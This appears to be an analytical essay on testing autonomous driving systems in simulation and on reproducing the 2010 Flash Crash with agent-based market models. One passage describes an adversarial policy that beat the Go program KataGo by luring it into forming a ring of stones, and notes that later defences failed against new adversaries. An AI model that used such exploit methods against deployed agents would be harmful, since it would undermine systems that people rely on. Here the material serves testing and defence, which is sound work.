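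A crash also reveals little about its cause. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that one car may crash because it recognised the danger late and another because it attended to the wrong part of the scene. A search that scores only the collision treats the two as equal, and retraining on the results may not fix the underlying weakness.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The main objection to adversarial testing is that the adversary can just drive into the car being tested. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that this happens often. It reports that a manual analysis of 192 crashes produced by the search tool AV-Fuzzer attributed 151 to the other vehicles. Another method gave the other vehicles random starting positions and constant speeds, and they were responsible for all 1,109 crashes. The share was lower for a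 third tool, DriveFuzz, where other vehicles were responsible for 10 of 31 crashes.

One reply is to restrict the counterparts to plausible behaviour. Testers can limit how hard a simulated car may brake or turn, or penalise improbable actions, as adaptive stress testing does. This rules out absurd attacks, but plausible behaviour can still cause an unavoidable crash, for example when a child runs out from between parked cars.

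A better reply is to ask whether a good driver would have avoided the crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) builds this question into its testing system, CARS. After a crash, CARS replays the adversary's path exactly but replaces the system under test with a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. It attributes the crash to the system under test only if the model driver avoids it.

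Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second finds the road blocked. A reference driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 49 metres to stop. If the obstacle appears 55 metres ahead and the automated car hits it, the crash counts against the car. If it appears 40 metres ahead, the crash doesn't count. (These values are only illustrative.)

CARS uses a diffusion model to drive the adversary, and a separate classifier picks the surrounding vehicle that poses the greatest threat as the traffic develops. The system under test in the main experiment was a simulated driving planner, itself a diffusion model, in scenes from the nuScenes dataset of urban driving. The results are shares of the crashes that each method produced, not crash rates:

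| Method | Crashes the reference driver would have avoided | Time steps with physically unrealistic adversary motion |
|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |

More than half of the crashes from the best rival method were therefore no evidence against the planner by this standard. The share of crashes judged avoidable depends on the reference driver. For CARS, it was 79.7% and 97.1% under two alternative driver models, and 73.8% of cases were avoidable under all three models. The result was similar when Xiao and colleagues substituted other planners, but the share fell to 57.5% at German roundabouts, where a real driver might avoid a crash by steering and their reference driver can only brake.

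The replay has another weakness for studying interacting agents because it keeps the adversary's path fixed even when the reference driver acts differently from the original car. In the original run, the adversary was reacting to the car and trying to hit it, so if the car had braked earlier, the adversary might have adjusted and hit it anyway. Some crashes that count as avoidable may therefore be avoidable only if the adversary doesn't react.

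Xiao and colleagues also use one adversary at a time and leave coordinated threats to future work. Their rule is designed for judging a single vehicle, which suits a regulator who has to approve that vehicle but fits a multi-agent crisis less well. If the rule were applied in turn to the two robotaxis that collide at the bad turn, both could be found at fault, or neither. In either case, the companies still wouldn't learn whether they could prevent the collision by agreeing on who gives way.

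### Passing a hard test and failing an easy one

Li and colleagues take a different approach to fairness, which is to calculate in advance whether a test has a safe solution. In one of their tests, the car under test wants to merge onto a main road. Another vehicle approaches at the speed limit v, and a stationary vehicle blocks the road beyond the junction. The car can safely go first if

T ≤ x_a / v and B ≤ x_f

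where T is the time it needs to reach the merge point, x_a is the approaching vehicle's distance from that point, B is the car's stopping distance at the speed it will have reached by then, and x_f is the distance from the merge point to the stationary vehicle. If the car needs 4 seconds and the speed limit is 15 metres per second, the approaching vehicle must be at least 60 metres away. If it is closer, the car should wait.

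A gap of exactly 60 metres is the hardest test that still allows the car to go first, but a car that passes it may still fail with an easier gap of 80 metres. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that five sometimes crashed or broke a rule after passing a harder version of the test. The five included all four that use a neural network for the entire driving task. These failures made up between 1.7% and 7.3% of the test cases in the affected types of scenario.

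The autopilots were also inconsistent in the middle of a manoeuvre. CARLA's own autopilot accelerated safely through one junction in front of an approaching car. When the researchers started a new run from partway through that manoeuvre, with the same positions and speeds, the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided. None of the eight autopilots was consistent in this sense when accelerating, and seven were also inconsistent when braking.

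Li and colleagues conclude that strong safety guarantees are impossible with current methods, and that developers need to design autopilots to behave consistently so that the results of a limited number of tests also apply to untested situations. Their evidence comes from open autopilots in four simple kinds of encounter, and commercial robotaxis may do better. But their finding means that an autopilot that survives the worst situation a search can find may still crash in an easier one that nobody tried. This undermines a common justification for worst-case testing, which is that a system that handles the hardest case will also handle easier ones, as a bridge that holds the maximum load will hold a smaller one.

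They also warn against counting each crash as a separate discovery. Of 330 scenarios from a tool called DoppelTest, 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those were distinct cases. The other 48 differed from these only in objects that should not have affected the car's decisions.

### Opponents for learned agents

The curse of rarity also makes failures in a well-trained agent hard to find. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues proposed learning from weaker versions of the agent, such as those from earlier in its training, which fail often. They used those failures to train a network to predict which situations are dangerous, then concentrated their tests of the finished agent on those situations. In simulations of driving and humanoid control, this found failures far faster than random testing, and weighting the results still gave an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. The method relies on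 the finished agent failing in roughly the same situations as its weaker versions, so it may miss a fault that only appears late in training.

A determined opponent can find serious flaws even in a very strong agent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The adversary won nearly all its games, although it did not play Go well otherwise. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe, and then captured the ring. Human experts learned the technique and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

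KataGo's opponent made only legal moves, and KataGo could have won with better play, so it did not face an impossible situation. Ordinary games against strong opponents had not exposed the fault, because strong players have little reason to play this way.

Tseng and colleagues later tried three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on that attack. Fixing the failures found in a search does not necessarily remove the weakness behind them.

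The Go result also shows that "most probable" is a limited guide. Other drivers rarely want a collision, so it makes sense to rank dangerous manoeuvres by how often drivers make them. But an agent that competes with others for money or territory may face opponents that gain from its mistakes. An opponent that knows of a weakness can exploit it in every encounter, however rarely the weakness appeared in past data.

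### When a search finds nothing

Finding a failure by search proves that it can happen in the model. Testers can often check whether it can also happen in the real world, as the ScenGE team partly did with closed-road trials.

A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft tests of ACAS X, the algorithm found no near collision. Lee and colleagues say that in such cases either none was reachable from that starting position or the algorithm missed one, and there is no way to tell which from the result.

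If 2,000 independent random runs contain no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate under the base distribution is below about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. No comparable formula exists for 2,000 iterations of a directed search, because each run is selected based on earlier ones and the search may never return to a region that looked safe at first. Testers can evaluate a search by planting known faults in the system and counting how many it finds, but the result applies only to faults similar to the planted ones.

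Formal verification can go further and prove that no run of a model ends in failure. Lee and colleagues explain that it is hard to apply to large, complex systems, so engineers often use it on simplified models or parts of a system. Even a complete proof would cover only the actions the model allows the counterparts to take.

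## Do simulated road users behave like real ones before a crash?

Importance sampling and adversarial search both need simulated road users that react as real ones would. Developers can replay recorded traffic, so that every vehicle except the one being tested repeats its original path. They can write rules, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car in front and how fast that gap is closing. Or they can train a neural network on recorded traffic to produce drivers that react to their surroundings.

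A simulated cut-in can end in a crash just because the other driver follows a recording instead of reacting. In an imaginary recording, an automated car stays in its lane at 20 metres per second while a driver in the next lane approaches from behind at 25. New software moves the automated car into that driver's lane, 20 metres ahead. In a replay, the driver keeps going at 25 and hits the car four seconds later. A real driver who took a full second to react could avoid the crash by braking very gently, at less than 1 metre per second squared.

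If the software cuts in only 5 metres ahead, the simulation instead understates the danger. A rule-based driver with no reaction time avoids the car by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, but a real driver who needs a second to react hits it before braking.

According to *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), drivers replayed from recordings seem far more aggressive than real ones because they never deviate from their route, while rule-based drivers are too accommodating. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) still uses replay to test a driving program on unfamiliar datasets. This is reasonable as long as the program stays close to the recorded path, but the further it departs, the less informative its crashes are.

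Simulated drivers learned from recordings are supposed to avoid both errors. SMART, a model that many researchers build on, divides each vehicle's motion into short pieces and predicts the next piece from the earlier ones and the map, much as a language model predicts the next word. Small mistakes can accumulate, because the model will probably predict badly once a simulated driver drifts into a situation missing from the recordings. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, therefore train SMART further inside the simulation, where its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. They acknowledge that pieces half a second long may make the drivers less responsive in fast-changing traffic. At that length, a simulated driver makes only about four decisions in the last two seconds before an impact, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres between decisions.

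### Scoring realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a widely used test of such drivers. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and a map, and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains that the recording contains only one real future for each starting point, so nobody can compare the simulated futures with the full range of real ones. The score therefore measures how probable the recorded future is according to the 32 simulations.

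For example, if a real driver is travelling at 12 metres per second at some moment, and a quarter of the simulated speeds for that driver fall in the same narrow band, the moment scores 0.25 for speed. The scoring program averages these scores over time and road users for each of ten measures, including acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The final score is a weighted average of the ten.

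Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026 but kept its leaderboards open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. In a comparison Ahmadi and colleagues published in May 2026, their own model leads with 0.7867, followed by TrajTok at 0.7861. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.3985 for a driver who continues at the last recorded speed and heading.

The leader's margin is too small to mean much. An older model, TrafficBots V1.5, scores 0.7167 in one of these papers and 0.6988 in the other, a difference 30 times as large as that margin. The scores probably differ because Ahmadi and colleagues assume a perfect traffic-light score for all models, since earlier challenges did not measure it.

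Even an exact copy of the recording would score below 1, because a driver's speed varies over eight seconds and each band contains only some of the copied speeds. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, found a ceiling of 0.82 on a cleaned set of recordings, where random driving scored 0.454. The leading models seem close to the ceiling, although the figures come from different recordings. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that scores may have levelled off partly because the measure is inadequate, not because the simulators can't be improved.

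### The last two seconds

A high score is good evidence that simulated traffic resembles everyday traffic, but almost no evidence that it does so just before a crash. If one test scenario in 10,000 ended in a real crash, a model that scored zero on every such scenario would lose less than 0.0001 points overall. That loss is smaller than the standard error of about 0.0003 that Ahmadi and colleagues report for their scores.

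Real crashes may be even rarer than that in the recordings, and labelling errors greatly outnumber them. Cornelisse examined 5,000 scenarios from Waymo's training data and found an apparent collision in 4.2% of the recorded paths and an apparent departure from the road in 16.3%. Since the recordings are of ordinary driving, the collisions are almost certainly errors. Cornelisse then scored a hypothetical driver that copied the recorded paths but never collided or left the road. It scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard, because collisions and road departures make up half the weight in the score. Beyond some point, a model can raise its score by reproducing errors in the data.

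Some entrants in the first challenge discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues object that real traffic includes distracted drivers, so discarding collisions removes the rare events that a safety test needs. It can also remove crashes that the automated car caused, which makes the car look safer than it is.

A model can even score higher on realism and collide more often. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART, which was trained on 52 days of human driving, with drivers that learned mostly by practising against copies of themselves, plus a little human data to keep them realistic. SMART had the higher realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but it collided more often.

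The scoring also doesn't account for when things happen. A simulated driver who brakes as hard and for as long as the real one, but two seconds too late, can get the same acceleration score as one who brakes on time. The measures of distance and time to collision would reflect part of the difference, but they also pool all the moments of a run. Timing matters greatly just before a crash. Liu and Feng give the example of a jaywalker, where a small error in the predicted path can lead to a needless stop or a collision.

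Perhaps the challenge's most serious gap is that it doesn't test how simulated drivers respond to anything new. The recording shows how people reacted to what the automated car did, and entrants simulate that car as well as the traffic around it. A model could score well and still react badly when a car running new software cuts in, although replay was abandoned because of this same problem. Montali and colleagues say that running the entries against separate driving software would be valuable. The challenge also doesn't let anyone enter the scene after the simulation starts, so it can't include a child who appears from behind a parked van.

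### Matching real crashes

A more direct check is to compare simulated crashes with real ones, as *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan and colleagues, 2023) does for a single roundabout. Its simulator, NeuralNDE, uses a neural network that learned from recorded trajectories how vehicles interact. Two further components adjust how dangerous situations develop, so that crashes and near misses occur about as often as in reality.

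The roundabout had 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre driven, and the simulation produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, both about one crash every 8,000 kilometres. The simulated crashes also resembled those in police reports for 2016 to 2020 in their mix of types and their severity. This is much better evidence than a realism score because it concerns crashes themselves, and a model is less likely to match their types and severity by luck than to match the overall rate.

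However, police reports mostly describe outcomes. Two rear-end collisions can have the same type and severity even though one driver braked late and the other never braked, and an automated car might avoid the first but not the second. The match also covers only one roundabout and only crashes between human drivers.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced CrashSim in October to address what happens before the impact. Peng and colleagues argue that existing crash generators have three biases: simulated drivers rarely make an emergency response, they move implausibly (often accelerating into the collision or leaving the road), and some types of crash are far too common.

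CrashSim starts with an ordinary scene from nuScenes. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, views the scene from above and picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash. The program then searches a library of reconstructed crashes and near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. It looks first for the right type of conflict, then for a similar event, and finally for an eight-second stretch that resembles the vehicle's recent motion. It applies the speeds and turns from the last six seconds of that stretch, starting at the vehicle's current position. A diffusion model turns the result into paths for all the surrounding traffic, keeping the chosen vehicle close to the real pattern and timing.

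Peng and colleagues divide a crash into intention, risk awareness, emergency response and collision. The emergency response made up 32% of the process in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim, and 12% in CrashSim without its library of real crashes. The library therefore closed half of the gap, but simulated drivers still spent about a third less of the process trying to avoid the collision than real drivers did. Two older generators, Strive and LD-scene, produced little emergency response.

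CrashSim's mix of crash types was also closer to reality with the vision-language model than without it. Matching the real proportions of five broad crash types would require changing the type of about 9% of crashes with the model and 28% without it. Part of this agreement comes from giving the model the real crash statistics as guidance. Lane-change crashes are still too common because the nuScenes scenes contain many cars in adjacent lanes.

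CrashSim's "risk awareness" stage begins when the time to collision, the distance or the closing speed passes a threshold. The name is misleading because passing a threshold shows that danger exists but not that the driver has noticed it. A driver looking at a phone would count as aware. CrashSim may reproduce how endangered cars move without capturing why some drivers respond and others don't. This matters when the tested car does something that no driver in the library faced.

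The researchers used CrashSim to build a test set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and ran five driving programs on it. On a normalised scale, the performance gap between the best and worst programs grew from 0.08 in ordinary scenes to 0.58 in the test set. The set separates programs that perform similarly in ordinary traffic, although any hard enough test might do the same.

But CrashSim generates each scenario around the automated car's recorded path, then tests every driving program on the same fixed scenario. As in a replay, the dangerous driver cannot react if a program brakes early or changes lane. Peng and colleagues list more reactive surrounding traffic among their next steps.

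### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its software against real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the road users involved with the Waymo Driver. The crashes dated from 2008 to 2017, and the company left out those its cars would not have encountered, such as those outside its operating conditions (Waymo, *Replaying real life*, 2021).

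In 52 simulations the Waymo took the place of the road user who had started the crash, and it avoided every crash, 9to5Google reported. When it took the place of the one who had to respond, it avoided 82%. The second result is the real test of collision avoidance, since a car that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start the crashes that speeding and running lights cause. A follow-up, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, added a comparison to the second result by running a model of a human driver through the same crashes, except those in which another vehicle struck the car from behind. The human model drives as the Waymo did until the conflict starts, so the comparison isolates the response to danger.

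In a reconstructed crash, the other driver's mistake really happened, so it isn't an artefact of the simulator. But a set of crashes between humans leaves out every situation that people handle well and an automated car might not. Reconstructions can therefore show that a Waymo would have prevented many past deaths, but not what new kinds of crash Waymos might cause.

### Generated worlds

Most of the simulations above move boxes around a map and assume that the car detects every box. In driving research, *world model* now commonly means a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record next, often as video. Testers can use one to include perception errors, such as failing to see a dark truck at night. *Artemis* (2026) extends world models to several vehicles in one scene. Its dataset contains 11,283 sequences, each with two or three coordinated vehicles and four camera views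 per vehicle.

Improving a simulator's images does not make its drivers behave more realistically. The vehicles in the *Artemis* dataset follow rule-based templates for meeting, following and overtaking in the CARLA simulator, so a model trained on it learns only from those patterns of interaction. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a survey, warns against judging driving models by video realism alone and recommends also measuring prediction and safety.

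### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled the traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Many Waymos stopped at dark intersections with their hazard lights flashing, and traffic jams formed around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. A car may also occasionally send support staff a request to confirm that it is making the safest choice. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delays sometimes added to the congestion. The confirmation process dated from an early phase of deployment, according to IoT Insider. Waymo presumably had far fewer cars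 to support then.

A small overload is enough to cause long delays. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 2, almost no car has to wait. At 12 requests a minute, the queue grows by two cars every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front. These rates are invented, but any queue grows when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. The waiting cars can also block others, which may then need help.

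eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo as attributing the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. This may well be true of the city as a whole, but Waymo's own account of the backlog shows that its cars made matters worse in places. The 7,000 successful crossings don't settle how much worse, because that depends on how many cars waited, where and for how long.

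A simulation of one Waymo at one dark signal would probably have ended well, even in 7,000 separate runs, because staff would have been free to answer in each one. More realistic human drivers would not have helped reveal the problem. A crude model of the whole fleet could have revealed it, even with rule-based traffic, if the model included the support staff and a citywide outage. The hard part was deciding what to include, which Koopman's advice to plan for many cars needing help at once addresses.

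Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the support system treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported, and later began an update that gives them more information about regional power cuts. This ordinary deployment feedback should help in the next power cut, but it may do less for an earthquake or flood that makes hundreds of cars request help for another reason.

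### Cars from different companies

Most of the data behind these simulated road users came from human drivers, but robotaxis increasingly encounter each other. Research simulations often use copies of one driving program for all road users. The main test in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, for example, uses the same program for all 32. Copies may learn to cooperate in ways that fail with other programs, just as drivers who all keep left have no trouble until they meet someone who keeps right.

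*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) comes closer to simulating encounters between drivers unfamiliar with each other. It tests five driving programs in four kinds of surrounding traffic, including rule-based drivers and two kinds of learned drivers. *VehicleArena* (2026) places several vehicles in one simulated city, each controlled by its own AI agent. Neither paper tests the software of two robotaxi companies in the same simulation. If the companies have run such a test, the results are not widely known.

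Two robotaxi companies could have their software tested together in simulation without revealing how it works. Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, as a compiled program without seeing its inner workings, and the companies could give a neutral tester their software in the same form. Without such an arrangement, Tesla's engineers can model a Waymo only from their own cars' recordings of Waymos on the road.

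## Can an artificial market reproduce a crash?

Researchers who simulate financial markets can sometimes get data about other agents, which robotaxi companies lack. An electronic exchange records every order, and regulators can see who placed each one. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, gave order records to engineers at the University of Virginia, who used them to model the market where the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 began.

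The artificial market is an *agent-based model*, a simulation in which aggregate events, such as a price crash, result from many individual agents following rules. The modeller writes rules for the exchange and for each type of trader, and the traders' trades set the price. In principle, such a model can produce a crash that the modeller did not program.

### From one order to a falling market

Most electronic exchanges match buyers and sellers through a *limit order book*, a list of offers to buy or sell a certain quantity at a certain price or better. *CrashGym* (2026), which describes a simulated market for AI agents, sets out the usual rules. Orders with the best price trade first, and if prices are equal, the oldest order trades first. When a new order matches a waiting one, they trade at the waiting order's price.

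Suppose buyers are waiting to buy 50 contracts at $100, 50 at $99 and 50 at $98, and the cheapest seller offers 50 at $101. A fund then sells 120 contracts at once, at whatever price it can get. It sells 50 at $100, 50 at $99 and 20 at $98, leaving buyers for only 30 at $98. The gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price has grown from $1 to $3. Usually new orders soon fill the gap, and the price settles slightly below where it started.

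What happens next depends on the other traders. Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues (2012), in *Agent Based Model of the E-Mini Future*, modelled trading in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They divided its traders into six types:

| Trader type | Number | Average time between actions | Most contracts held | Share of trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
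| Small | 6,880 | 2 hours | 30 | 1% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,268 | 1 minute | no limit | 9% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 1 minute | no limit | 9% |
| Market makers | 176 | 20 seconds | 120 | 10% |
| Opportunistic | 5,808 | 2 minutes | 120 | 33% |
| High-frequency | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 3,000 | 38% |

The simulated market was 1/32 the size of the real one. Scaling down the number of high-frequency traders in proportion would have left half a trader, so the researchers used slower market makers instead. Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices.

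All these traders are "zero-intelligence" agents, which choose largely at random, without estimating what a contract is worth. *Scalable Agent-Based Modeling for Complex Financial Market Simulations* (2023) places them at the opposite extreme from the rational investors of economic theory. Hayes and colleagues preferred them because, when agents learn, a modeller cannot tell whether an outcome comes from the learning or from their interaction.

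Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Limit Order Book Information Level on Market Stability Metrics*, describe the rules in more detail. A trader's turn goes roughly like this:

1. A random draw, based on the usual speed of that type of trader, determines when the trader acts.
2. The trader cancels its previous order if that order is still waiting.
3. It chooses whether to buy or sell. For most types this is a coin toss, but once a trader has used up more than half of its position limit, the odds favour trades that bring it back.
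4. It draws a size and a price from the orders that real traders of its type placed.
5. The exchange executes the order or adds it to the book.

For high-frequency traders, the probability of buying is instead the quantity wanted at the best buying price, divided by the sum of that quantity and the quantity on offer at the best selling price.

These rules are enough to start a feedback loop. Before the fund's sale, both quantities were 50, so a high-frequency trader was equally likely to buy or sell. Now they are 30 and 50, so its probability of buying is 37.5%. If a market maker with a limit of 120 contracts bought 90 from the fund, its probability of buying again is 1 − 90/120, or 25%. Neither rule includes a crash, but both make the next order more likely to be a sale, and fewer buyers are waiting for it.

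Real markets have harsher feedback loops, in which falling prices trigger sales that lower prices further. A stop-loss order sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, can also force sales. *CrashGym* allows an account to hold a position worth up to 20 times its initial cash. At that limit, a 5% fall wipes out the cash. A real lender would usually demand more money or sell the position before then, and a sale would lower the price for every other borrower.

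ABIDES, a widely used simulator for AI research, provides an exchange to which researchers can add their own traders, so they don't have to build the exchange themselves.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day on 6 May, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. Then one firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth over $4 billion. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) stresses that there was no single culprit.

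The algorithm's target was to sell about 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the target for the next would be 9,000. If traders doubled the volume by passing the same contracts around, the target would rise to 18,000.

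Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. the futures fell about 3%, and the worst of the crash came between 2:45 and 2:46, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall. The Dow Jones index dropped 5% in less than five minutes and recovered most of its losses in the next fifteen.

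### What the Virginia model reproduced

Paddrik and colleagues' model matches ordinary trading well. High-frequency traders account for 38% of the volume in both the real and the simulated market, and they cancel 77% of their orders in the simulation, compared with 70–80% in the real market. When the researchers added a large seller like the one in 2010, the price collapsed and the supply of waiting orders dried up, much as in the real crash.

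They then ran the market 2,000 times and varied only the seller's target, from 0% to 9% of the previous minute's volume. The probability of a crash rose rapidly once the target exceeded about 4%. This suggests that the same sale would have been much safer at a slower pace.

However, the researchers built much of the crash into the simulation themselves. They supplied the seller and specified the price levels at which other traders pull out. Automated traders begin to retreat when the price is 24 ticks below its moving average (a tick is the smallest possible price change), and fundamental traders withdraw when it is 70 ticks from the day's opening price. Such withdrawals do much to turn a fall into a crash. The researchers also based the traders' behaviour on records of four days, including the day of the crash.

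*An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments in which the official explanation's proposed cause produces a crash in a market that resembles the real one. The paper says that these experiments confirm the leading hypothesis about the cause, but "confirm" is too strong because another cause might produce a crash as well. The same problem affects *Liquidity Withdrawal and the 'Flash Crash' on May 6, 2010*, whose simulation produces realistic price statistics but starts from five hypotheses in the regulators' preliminary report.

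### Later models

In *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024) object that the Virginia model reproduced only the rough shape of the crash. Their simulated market advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and its traders follow simple strategies. Fundamental traders buy when the price is below an estimate of the contract's true value and sell when it is above. Momentum traders follow recent price movements. Market makers normally wait for others to trade with them, but once their holdings reach a limit they sell at whatever price they can get.

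Gao and colleagues still had to add the big seller and supply the true value from outside the model, but they learned more about what makes a crash deep. The crash was shallower when fundamental traders traded more often, presumably because they started buying at the low prices sooner. Raising the seller's share of volume or the market makers' limit could deepen the crash in one range and reduce it in another. A regulator who tested only two values of a limit could draw the wrong conclusion about a third.

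*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a simpler market to study AI traders. It has no order book, and each second the price moves in proportion to the difference between buying and selling, plus random noise. A programme that sells 220,000 shares over five minutes lowers the price by 9.2%, but the price recovers within minutes. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers it by only 2.6%. The larger programme sells less than twice as many shares but causes a fall three and a half times as deep, mainly because it sells them much faster.

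According to the paper, the market fell about 9% in the 2010 crash, so the simulated crash is about the right size. But that size depends on how far the formula moves the price for each share sold. With the right value for that setting, a simulation can match the depth of a crash without including the process that caused it.

*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) starts each of its 500 runs from a randomly chosen real event and uses the lengths of that event's phases as initial targets. It also changes the traders' behaviour from one phase to the next. This may produce useful synthetic data, but realistic timing in such a simulation is poor evidence that the traders' interactions would have produced that timing by themselves.

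### Why different models pass the same test

*Calibration* means choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches observed data. Nobody can expect an artificial market to reproduce the actual price at 2:45 p.m. on a given day, so modellers usually aim for "stylised facts", which are statistical regularities that appear in many markets:

- **Fat tails.** Extreme price changes are far more common than a normal distribution predicts. Under a normal distribution, a daily move of five standard deviations would occur about once in 7,000 years, but real stock markets have had many in living memory.
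- **Volatility clustering.** Large changes tend to follow large changes, in either direction.
- **No autocorrelation.** A rise says almost nothing about whether the next change will be a rise or a fall.
- **Aggregation.** Price changes over longer periods look more like a normal distribution.

This test rules out many bad models, including any in which prices follow a simple random walk with normally distributed steps, but it doesn't identify the right one. Jacob Leal and Napoletano (2014), in *Rock around the Clock*, built a market that also reproduces the main stylised facts. Its crashes have a different origin, though. High-frequency traders play a fundamental role in generating them, by opening wide gaps between buying and selling prices and by all selling at once. According to Gao and colleagues' summary of the official account, high-frequency traders made the real crash worse but did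 not trigger it.

The choice between these explanations affects policy. Regulators could limit how fast a seller may trade if large automated sales are to blame, but that limit would leave much of the danger in place if high-frequency traders can cause a crash among themselves. Jacob Leal and Napoletano's results also complicate any rule against cancelling orders, because in their artificial market more cancellation by high-frequency traders made crashes more frequent but shorter.

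Such different models pass partly because the exchange itself seems to produce some of the stylised facts. Gode and Sunder showed in 1993 that a simulated market of zero-intelligence traders, which have no strategy, could be highly efficient, and argued that some stylised facts may depend more on a market's design than on how its traders behave. If such traders can largely pass a test, passing it is weak evidence that a modeller has understood real traders' strategies.

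Another reason is that stylised facts mostly describe ordinary trading. Even the fat tails summarise many large price changes, most of which are not crashes. A stricter test would use a crash left out of the calibration, but there are few to choose from.

### A small error that doubles the crash

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine that leveraged funds must start selling once the price has fallen 1% in a day. From then on, each fall of 1% forces sales that lower the price by another k%. After an initial shock of 1%, the total fall in per cent is

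1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If k is 0.8, the shock grows fivefold and the price falls 5%. If k is 0.9, it grows tenfold and the price falls 10%. An error of 0.1 in k can therefore double the crash. At k = 1, the price keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it, such as a trading pause or a new group of buyers.

Calm days give no information about k, because no fund has to sell until the price has fallen 1%. Models with k = 0.8 and k = 0.9 would produce identical prices on those days and match the stylised facts of calm trading equally well. They would also be hard to tell apart early in a crash. After three rounds of forced selling, the total fall is 2.95% with k = 0.8 and 3.44% with k = 0.9, a difference that ordinary noise could easily hide.

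Observing a complete crash would help only if researchers also knew the size of the initial shock. A 10% fall could come from a 1% shock with k = 0.9 or a 2% shock with k = 0.8. This is a simplified version of the disagreement about the 2010 crash, which some models reproduce with a large seller and others with strong reactions among the traders.

Real feedback varies because low prices eventually attract buyers and funds run out of assets to sell. The formula therefore shows how sensitive a crash is to its parameters and should not serve as a forecast.

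### Traders respond to the rules

Even if researchers could measure k exactly, the value would describe traders under the rules of that time, and traders change their strategies when the rules change. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 against using relationships from past data to predict the effects of a new policy.

Hayes and colleagues used a simulation to test a proposed rule that would make traders leave each order in place for a minimum time. When they raised the minimum from zero to 1.25 seconds, prices became steadier. High-frequency firms had objected that the rule would make them place their orders further from the best price, widening the gap between buying and selling prices, but the gap narrowed slightly in the simulation.

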